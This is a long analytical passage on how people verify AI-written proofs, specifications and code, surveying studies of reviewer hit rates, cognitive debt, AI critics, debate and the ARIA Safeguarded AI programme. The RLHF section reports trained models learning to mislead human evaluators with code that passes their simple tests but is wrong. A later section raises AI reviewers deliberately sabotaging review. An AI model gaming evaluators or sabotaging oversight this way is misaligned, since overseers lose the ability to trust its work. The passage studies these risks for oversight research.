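The Lean proof is about 43.1 million lines long. Its main theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, a separate AI-written library, where about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit into none of the list's infinite families. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. The author considers the existence of the proof by far the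 best evidence that the definitions are right.

That evidence is quite strong for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too loose might let extra groups onto the list, which would make completeness easier to prove. A person, or a further theorem that establishes more about each group, would have to rule out those extra groups.

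Readers may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the theorems in its October 2026 collection of mathematics papers. For about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper. Someone who saw that the paper came with Lean code but didn't open the code could easily be misled.

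Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. A formal proof can reach the same result by a different argument, so the mismatch doesn't by itself cast doubt on the theorem. But mathematicians who want to understand the result will read the written proof, and the formal check does not establish that the written proof is correct.

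### Errors that nobody found

Project teams can count the errors they found, but calculating a hit rate also requires knowing how many they missed. The 600 issues in the textbook project could be nearly all of the errors or only half. People found the missing condition in the logic rule because a later theorem depended on the rule, and the rule might still be wrong if no later proof had used it.

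A team can estimate how many errors remain by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so may have found about half of all the errors. In that case, the total is about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

This calculation assumes that each reviewer is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed. But some errors are harder for everyone, as Knight and Leveson's programmers and the studies of Z suggest. If both reviewers find the easy errors, their findings will overlap a good deal and the estimate will be too low.

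### Cognitive debt in software teams

Most software teams have no formal specification, so they depend even more on what people know about the system. A shortfall in this understanding is called cognitive debt. Some researchers use the term for a loss of engagement or skill in individuals, but Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding. Under this definition, nobody has to understand the entire system, as long as the team as a whole understands it well enough to change it safely.

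Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes students who used AI to build a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Student projects also ran into this kind of trouble before AI, so the story is an illustration and can't show how much AI contributed.

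Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt, the lack of a written record of a system's goals, limits and reasons. A reviewer needs this record to validate a model. For example, a note that process 1 may stop needing the file would let someone who had never worked on the lock reject a model that makes the processes alternate. Storey warns against leaving the documentation to AI as well, because a team may then have explanations that look complete even though no one has understood the system.

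In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) analysed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by software professionals. Some wrote that they could not explain code they had approved, and others that the volume of AI-written code forced them to review it less deeply. One wrote that this code looked so polished that it seemed fine before they had examined it. Another wrote that when nobody knew the system, it might take four hours to repair a fault that someone who knew it could repair in ten minutes.

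Several also worried about losing the skill to supervise AI. Supervising a coding agent requires being able to code, so a developer who codes less may become a worse supervisor without noticing. The articles present this argument, that general skill fades with delegation, as a concern or a personal impression, not as a measurement.

These accounts help explain how understanding might be lost, but not how often it is. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately did not count how many sources made each point. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which mostly turn up people who think there is a problem. The sources are also not fully independent. The largest number appeared in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey, one of the study's researchers, brought "cognitive debt" into wider use. The researchers excluded articles that merely restated the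 post, but it may still have shaped how the remaining sources described the problem.

As a remedy, some writers would require a developer to explain a change before the team accepts it, including how it could fail and why they chose that approach. One writer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Others sketch their own solution before asking the AI, and the experiments with disguised arguments suggest that reviewers should do the same. Teams could also watch for signs of cognitive debt, such as longer repair times, but slow repairs can have many causes, and none of the proposed signs measures understanding directly.

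Diaries written during a project avoid some of the selection bias, because they include people who had not planned to write about lost understanding. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), Ahmad studied 621 diaries by 207 students who had used AI in team projects. According to the summary in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), students accepted code without understanding it, used code that did not suit their project, skipped checks, and lost skills by depending on AI. Some also used AI to help them understand the code.

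The same review concludes that how often people use AI is a poor indicator of how well they understand their system. A student who delegates a lot but tests and explains the results may understand the system well, while another may delegate only one crucial part and not know how it works. Diaries can record only the gaps in understanding that students noticed, and in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, many people who had used an assistant noticed no difference in how well they understood the code.

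### What engineers say about their reviews

A 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe how their organisations review AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports the results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
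| Understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail | 58% |
| Mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before adding it to the product | 82% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system | 18% |
| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code that they wrote | 47% |

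CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. It benefits if managers believe that their staff can't keep up with reviews, or that an agent should not review its own code. The company therefore had an interest in which questions the survey asked, though this doesn't make the answers false. The 26 per cent figure counts only people who were "very" confident, so the other 74 per cent didn't necessarily feel they understood AI-written changes poorly.

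A large share of respondents review code manually and a large share have agents review their own code, so many organisations evidently do both. Three quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check removes the tool's false alarms, but it doesn't catch errors the tool misses unless the person also reads the rest of the code.

The survey answers describe how well people think they understand the code, and they can be wrong about this. The formal methods experts in Siu and colleagues' experiment were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Organisations could compare these impressions with the errors that reach their customers, but only 22 per cent of respondents said their organisation tracks those errors. Tracking them would still miss errors that no customer had run into yet.

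### How readers decide what to check

Klowden and Tao argue that machine-made proofs may lack "smell", their term for the signs mathematicians use to judge an argument before checking it. A mathematician with poor intuition tends to make superficial mistakes as well as deep ones, so readers have reason to suspect a paper that looks careless. In a promising proof, the author explains which steps matter most and how they dealt with the main difficulties. If the strategy is sound, other mathematicians can probably repair a local error.

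Readers depend on these signs because many papers now exceed a hundred pages and referees don't always check them line by line. AI systems learn to produce text that looks like good human proofs, so a paper with a fundamental mistake may have no outward flaws. A reviewer who uses appearance to decide where to look would then search in the wrong places or stop too early. Klowden and Tao's argument fits the developer's remark about polished code, but they don't measure how many more errors readers miss.

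Once a proof assistant has checked a proof, a reader no longer needs intuition to judge whether it is correct. But Klowden and Tao warn that an AI trained only to produce correct proofs may write "odorless" ones, which establish a result but convey little about why it is true or whether the method would work elsewhere. A reader who learns little from each proof may find it harder to recognise when the next theorem's statement is wrong.

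Mathematicians faced a similar problem with the first large computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, which nobody could check fully by hand. They came to accept such proofs after researchers began publishing their code, separating the calculations from the conceptual argument, and checking the results independently.

### Changes in how people work

Some institutions now ask authors to show that they understand work that AI may have written. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the paper. The developer in Qiao and colleagues' experiment who passed most of the tests without looking at any files would struggle to meet such a requirement. But an author can rehearse an AI's explanation, and someone who can explain a proof may still miss an error in it.

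In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) would let people use results that nobody can yet explain, but would label them as verified but not yet understood and prioritize explaining them. They compare such results to lithium, which doctors prescribe without a complete account of how it works. They think over-reliance on AI is more likely to destroy people's ability to challenge a result and to do the work without AI than their ability to follow the result. They acknowledge that effort spent understanding known results leaves less for finding new ones.

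*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for rebuilding a team's understanding. A tour leads the reader through selected places in the code and explains how they relate. AI can suggest places to include and warn when a tour is out of date, but people choose what matters, verify the connections and write the explanation. Storey deliberately leaves this work to people because making a tour is meant to teach them as well as their readers. The generation experiments give this idea some support, especially the finding that people remembered explanatory texts better when they had to work out the order of the sentences.

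Authors who insist on checking everything themselves can also receive more AI-generated error reports than they have time to read. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that after 25 November 2026 he would stop looking at new reports of errors in his computer science books until he had published updated lists of the known ones. He had welcomed such reports for more than fifty years, but readers using language models were sending them faster than he could read them. He took a random sample of recent reports and found that the vast majority repeated errors that someone had already reported.

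## Experiments on human verifiers in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods also give people AI-generated criticism, but they are designed to let the human verifier, unlike Knuth, keep up with it and reach a sound verdict. The verifier's task differs between the main proposals, so delegation threatens them in different ways.

### What each method asks of a person

In critique, one AI produces an answer and another AI, the critic, lists the answer's flaws. The person decides which flaws are real and whether to accept the answer. The critic does much of the searching, so the person can judge the answer with a weaker understanding of it as a whole. The main danger is that the person checks less carefully and may not look for flaws the critic missed.

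In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the argument should narrow to a point that the judge can settle. If the debaters disagree about whether process 2 can wait forever for the lock, the judge only has to follow what happens after process 1 leaves for the last time. The judge doesn't need to know the model as well, but has to recognise sound reasoning when two fluent systems dispute it, so losing general skill is a larger threat than losing familiarity with the model.

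In a more ambitious proposal, people audit a formal model instead of judging an AI's answers one by one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI system a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. Software would then check a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People would still have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification captures what they mean by safe.

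This is the same task as reviewing a formal model, but much larger. It depends most on understanding the particular artefact, because the auditor has to work out what many definitions imply together. Siu and colleagues' participants did badly at a small version of this task. The finished proof may also make auditors less careful, just as a passing check can make reviewers of any model less careful.

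Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much a faulty world model can weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. If *ε* is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is about 90 per cent. Someone has to supply the value of *ε*, which depends partly on how many errors the auditors miss.

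Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. They place comprehensive handwritten specifications one level above specifications that an AI assembles from parts audited by people. Handwritten specifications that cover only a few simple properties rank below both. Because they assume success, their ranking doesn't show whether people make more errors when writing a specification or when auditing one.

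### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Donaldson's project, has put £59 million into this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, since general models would probably soon have many of the same abilities.

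In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

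The new plan gives people a more prominent role. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to "understand and audit carefully". The programme is looking for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger group of AI agents. Each auditor would be responsible for far more material than a reviewer is now, and people miss more of an automated system's failures when other work competes for their attention.

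### Judging with an AI critic's help

In an early test of AI critique, OpenAI researchers trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who saw the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked without them. The improvement was the same for flaws that writers had deliberately included to mislead the reader.

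Most of the flaws that people reported with AI help came directly from the AI. The number of AI criticisms they used was about equal to the number of flaws that unaided people found, which implies that assisted people contributed only about half as many flaws of their own. They may have searched less, or the AI may have listed flaws that they would have found anyway. In either case, the AI partly replaced their own search.

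McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did similar work with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their AI critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. When a person worked with a critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

OpenAI trained the critic on seeded errors. *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that trainers inserted mistakes into code written by ChatGPT and then described each one as if they had just discovered it. The same trainers compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which had caught the error because they had inserted it themselves.

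A critique of a long proof may itself be too hard for a person to judge, so some researchers would have an AI criticise the critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. At first, people wrote all the material:

| What the person did | Correct in English reading | Correct in mathematics |
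|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 49% | 66% |
| Judged two answers | 58% | 83% |
| Judged two critiques of the answers | 61% | 91% |
| Judged two critiques of those critiques | 67% | 94% |

People at the later stages could use more of other people's work, which would help even if critiques were no easier to judge than answers. A majority vote among seven people who answered separately takes about the same total effort as the last stage, and it was right 57 per cent of the time in English and 86 per cent in mathematics. The critiques therefore seem to have added eight to ten percentage points beyond the gain from extra labour.

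The results were weaker with AI-written material. On mathematics questions that were hard for them, participants got 44 per cent right alone, 69 per cent after reading answers from the stronger of two AI models, 70 per cent after also reading its critiques, and 66 per cent after a further round of critiques. The model's own answers were right 63 per cent of the time. Nearly all the benefit came from seeing the AI's answers rather than the critiques.

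### When an AI learns what people approve

Companies often train language models by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. If reviewers regularly miss some kind of error, this training can favour outputs that contain it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes a model's work harder to judge.

In the programming part, ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their choice. A pilot study had shown that people typically tried two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the share of its programs that people approved rose by 14 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The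 share of wrong verdicts rose from 31 to 46 per cent.

Another group had three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. In one version, people caught 59 per cent of the wrong answers before the training and 35 per cent after it.

The trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. Some passed the reviewers' simple tests but gave wrong results on other inputs. The remaining errors were therefore harder to recognise and in places that people were less likely to examine. The models were small and the reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But the same mechanism could easily affect formal work. If reviewers often overlook a missing "globally" in a temporal formula, training an AI on their approval will not discourage it from leaving the operator out.

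Researchers have also tried to train AI to produce solutions that are easier to check. One approach is prover-verifier games, which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) counts among the main families of oversight methods, along with critique and debate. In these games, developers reward an AI for solutions that a weaker system can check, hoping that people will find them easier to check too. For a specification, though, a clear argument helps the reviewer only if it is about what the user wanted.

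### Judging a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true half of the time.

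| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The improvement from debate is smaller than it looks. Guessing would have been right half of the time, and the individual judges started well below that, so part of their rise may be a return from unusually bad answers to ordinary ones. Only about 90 people judged a debate alone, so their accuracy of 58 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The voting results are stronger evidence, although the researchers calculated them afterwards from existing judgements. Group discussion after the debate did not help further.

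Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone in that analysis. An organisation could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts need a second look, although confidence did not predict accuracy among the formal methods experts in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

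*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62 to 69 per cent with debate and from 59 to 64 per cent with a single adviser. The difference between the methods could be due to chance. Among people who accepted the consensus, accuracy fell from 66 to 53 per cent when a single adviser argued against their initial view. Similarly, an engineer who rightly suspects a fault in a specification could be talked out of that suspicion if the only other opinion comes from the AI that wrote the specification.

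Formal work has an advantage that these debates lacked. A debater who claims that the lock can leave process 2 waiting forever can produce the steps that lead to this, and the model checker can confirm them. The judge then only has to decide whether this behaviour matters, which still requires knowledge of the system but much less skill at weighing rival arguments.

### Working with an AI that is usually right

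Unlike an adviser assigned the wrong side half of the time, the AI that most reviewers use chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and could question it as much as they liked. Its initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

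People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the AI, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying its initial answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which made no reliable difference to their overall accuracy. The arguments seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

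In a second study, people who checked an AI's long answers by searching online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A reviewer who starts from the AI's specification and looks for reasons to think it correct may also become more confident in it, even where it is wrong.

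*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), found that people and an AI together checked facts more accurately than either did alone. Of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the AI checker judged 87.7 per cent correctly, and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's judgements for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When people could also see web pages and quotations that the AI had collected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

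People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than people without help when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79 per cent of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71 per cent without help, and did no worse when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt. For formal review, this suggests showing people the sentence in the requirements that a formula represents, or a run of the model, before showing them any AI opinion on whether the formula is faithful.

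When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had practised the task, the quotations no longer helped. Showing these people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Help that suits novices can therefore hinder experts, as worked examples can.

The AI's confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to which sentences people should check. The best combination still left about 167 wrong verdicts. By the study's figures, roughly 125 of them were on sentences where the AI was confident, so no person had checked them. A team that lets an AI choose which parts of a specification a reviewer sees will similarly miss errors in the parts the AI leaves out, however good the reviewer is.

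### How much better the AI has to be

The hit rates from Oertel and colleagues' experiment give a break-even point. People missed 11.5 per cent of the seeded errors in code they had written alone and 20 per cent of those in code they had produced with an assistant, so delegation leaves fewer errors only if

AI's errors × 0.20 < person's errors × 0.115

The AI therefore has to make fewer than 57.5 per cent as many errors as the person would (0.115 / 0.20). People found 66.9 per cent of the errors in code they had never seen, which lowers the threshold to about 35 per cent (0.115 / 0.331).

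Suppose an engineer would make 40 errors in a project and the AI would make 20. An engineer who writes and reviews everything leaves between four and five errors, one who works closely with the AI leaves four, and one who reviews the AI's code only once it is finished leaves between six and seven. With the same AI, delegation can be slightly better or clearly worse than writing by hand, depending on how involved the engineer stays.

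These thresholds are only illustrative, because they come from simple errors that experimenters planted in small programs. People missed so few errors in their own and the AI-assisted code that the 57.5 per cent figure could plausibly be as low as a third or as high as 100 per cent. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although a misformalisation that undermines a safety proof can do more harm than a dozen errors that a test would expose.

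Hit rates can also change as the AI changes. In the question-answering experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the trained model than from the original. The trained model would have had to give 37 per cent fewer wrong answers for people to accept the same number as before. An organisation that measured its reviewers' hit rate with last year's AI can't assume that rate still holds.

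### Ways to keep reviewers able

Writing the specification oneself is the most direct safeguard, since it preserves the understanding that comes from making each choice. The higher hit rate for self-written code and the memory experiments support this. However, in the Isabelle project, writing by hand took five times as long as reviewing the AI's version. Greenman and colleagues also found that people make many errors when they write formulas themselves.

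A team can get some of the benefit by writing only the properties that matter most. For the lock, the engineer could leave the model to the AI and write two properties: the two processes are never inside at the same time, and any process that requests entry eventually enters. The second property would expose both the lock that nobody can enter and the one that forces the processes to alternate, but only if the engineer thinks to write it.

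Predicting before reading takes much less time. The reviewer spends a few minutes writing down what the model should allow and forbid, then compares this with what the AI produced. The disguised-argument experiments give some indirect support, and Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. But predicting first is not enough by itself. Recchia and colleagues had everyone answer before consulting the AI, and their participants still followed it readily and did worse than the AI alone. Most of them knew little about the questions, so their first answers gave them little reason to reject its advice. Predicting first should work better for engineers who know the system, which is a further reason to maintain that knowledge.

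Another safeguard is to have two formalisations written separately and check whether they mean the same thing. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. But if half of the errors in one also appear in the other, both are wrong in the same way in 2.5 per cent of cases, ten times as many, and comparing them won't expose those errors.

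The two versions can share errors, as the studies by Knight and Leveson and by Wang and colleagues showed. It would be safer to use different AI models, or have a person write one version, and to give each writer the original requirements instead of the other's summary. A second AI version takes little work to produce, but proving that two specifications are equivalent can be hard, and a person has to settle every disagreement. Each disagreement does give the reviewer a specific place to check, so this safeguard helps most with errors that people would otherwise fail to examine.

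Seeding errors is the only one of these measures that lets a team see how well its reviewers are doing, though it doesn't in itself improve the specification. It may also raise both hits and false alarms, as in visual search, so the team has to include items without errors too.

Measuring a reviewer's hit rate precisely takes many seeded errors. If a reviewer finds 32 of 40, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between self-written and AI-assisted code, a team would need about 280 seeded errors in each condition. Collections of work with known errors, such as *FindTheFlaws*, can supply some of the material, and teams can pool results from several reviewers. Teams also have to remove every seeded error from anything they intend to use.

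The seeded errors have to resemble the ones that reach reviewers in practice. An off-by-one error is easy to plant, but a test would usually catch it before review. It is more useful to delete a requirement from both the AI's specification and its explanation, because the reviewer can then find the omission only by knowing the system or reading the original request. Teams also need new kinds of seeded errors as AI systems change, because training on people's approval can reduce the errors that people usually look for.

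For routine work, predicting before reading seems the best first step, because it takes minutes and leaves a record that the team can turn into tests. Writing by hand and comparing separate formalisations are better reserved for high-stakes specifications. Occasional seeded reviews can show whether any of these practices has raised the hit rate enough to justify the time.

### Whether AI reviewers make people unnecessary

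AI systems can already do much of this checking, so preserving the skill in people may seem pointless. By 2024, the AI critics in McAleese and colleagues' study caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI checker was more accurate than individual people, and sending people the sentences it was confident about would have made the results worse. Recchia and colleagues found that people who could question an AI did worse than the AI alone. In such cases, adding a human reviewer can leave more errors than using the AI alone.

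Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgements but gave mixed results for weaker AI models. People gained more from debate, but this does not make them better judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people, who reached 58 per cent. The groups are not fully comparable, because the researchers had arranged for many of the people to start with false beliefs.

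The objection is strongest where a written standard defines what counts as an error. An AI can compare every restriction in a puzzle description with a formal specification, look for vacuous properties, and repeat both checks after each edit without tiring. It raises false alarms, but these are manageable. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a code reviewer that developers can set to report either only the most serious and certain faults or as many as possible. A newer model found more faults, with higher precision. Repeating such checks by hand is probably a waste of time.

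It is weaker when the model has to be judged against what somebody wants. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of human preferences, and that AI systems are unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. An AI reviewer may well notice sooner than the engineer that the lock makes the processes alternate. But the engineer, or someone who uses the system, has to say whether process 1 might stop needing the file. To answer, they need to know the system and understand the model well enough to follow the question, but they don't need to be able to find a misplaced bracket in thousands of lines.

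People are also needed because the AI reviewer may fail in the same way as the AI author. In the Isabelle project, the agent's simulated referees accepted a paper well before the human reviewers did. Jain and colleagues raise the more serious possibility of future systems deliberately sabotaging the review. Several different AI reviewers reduce the risk of shared accidental errors, but don't establish that any of them is trustworthy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

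This is a reason to have capable people check AI reviewers, but it doesn't justify requiring a human signature on every output. A person who can't find the errors that AI reviewers miss adds delay and gives managers false reassurance. An organisation could test its human reviewers by seeding errors that its AI reviewers have missed and counting how many the people find. If they find almost none, they need better training, better tools or a smaller share of the work. Until they improve, the organisation should not count their approval as a separate safeguard.
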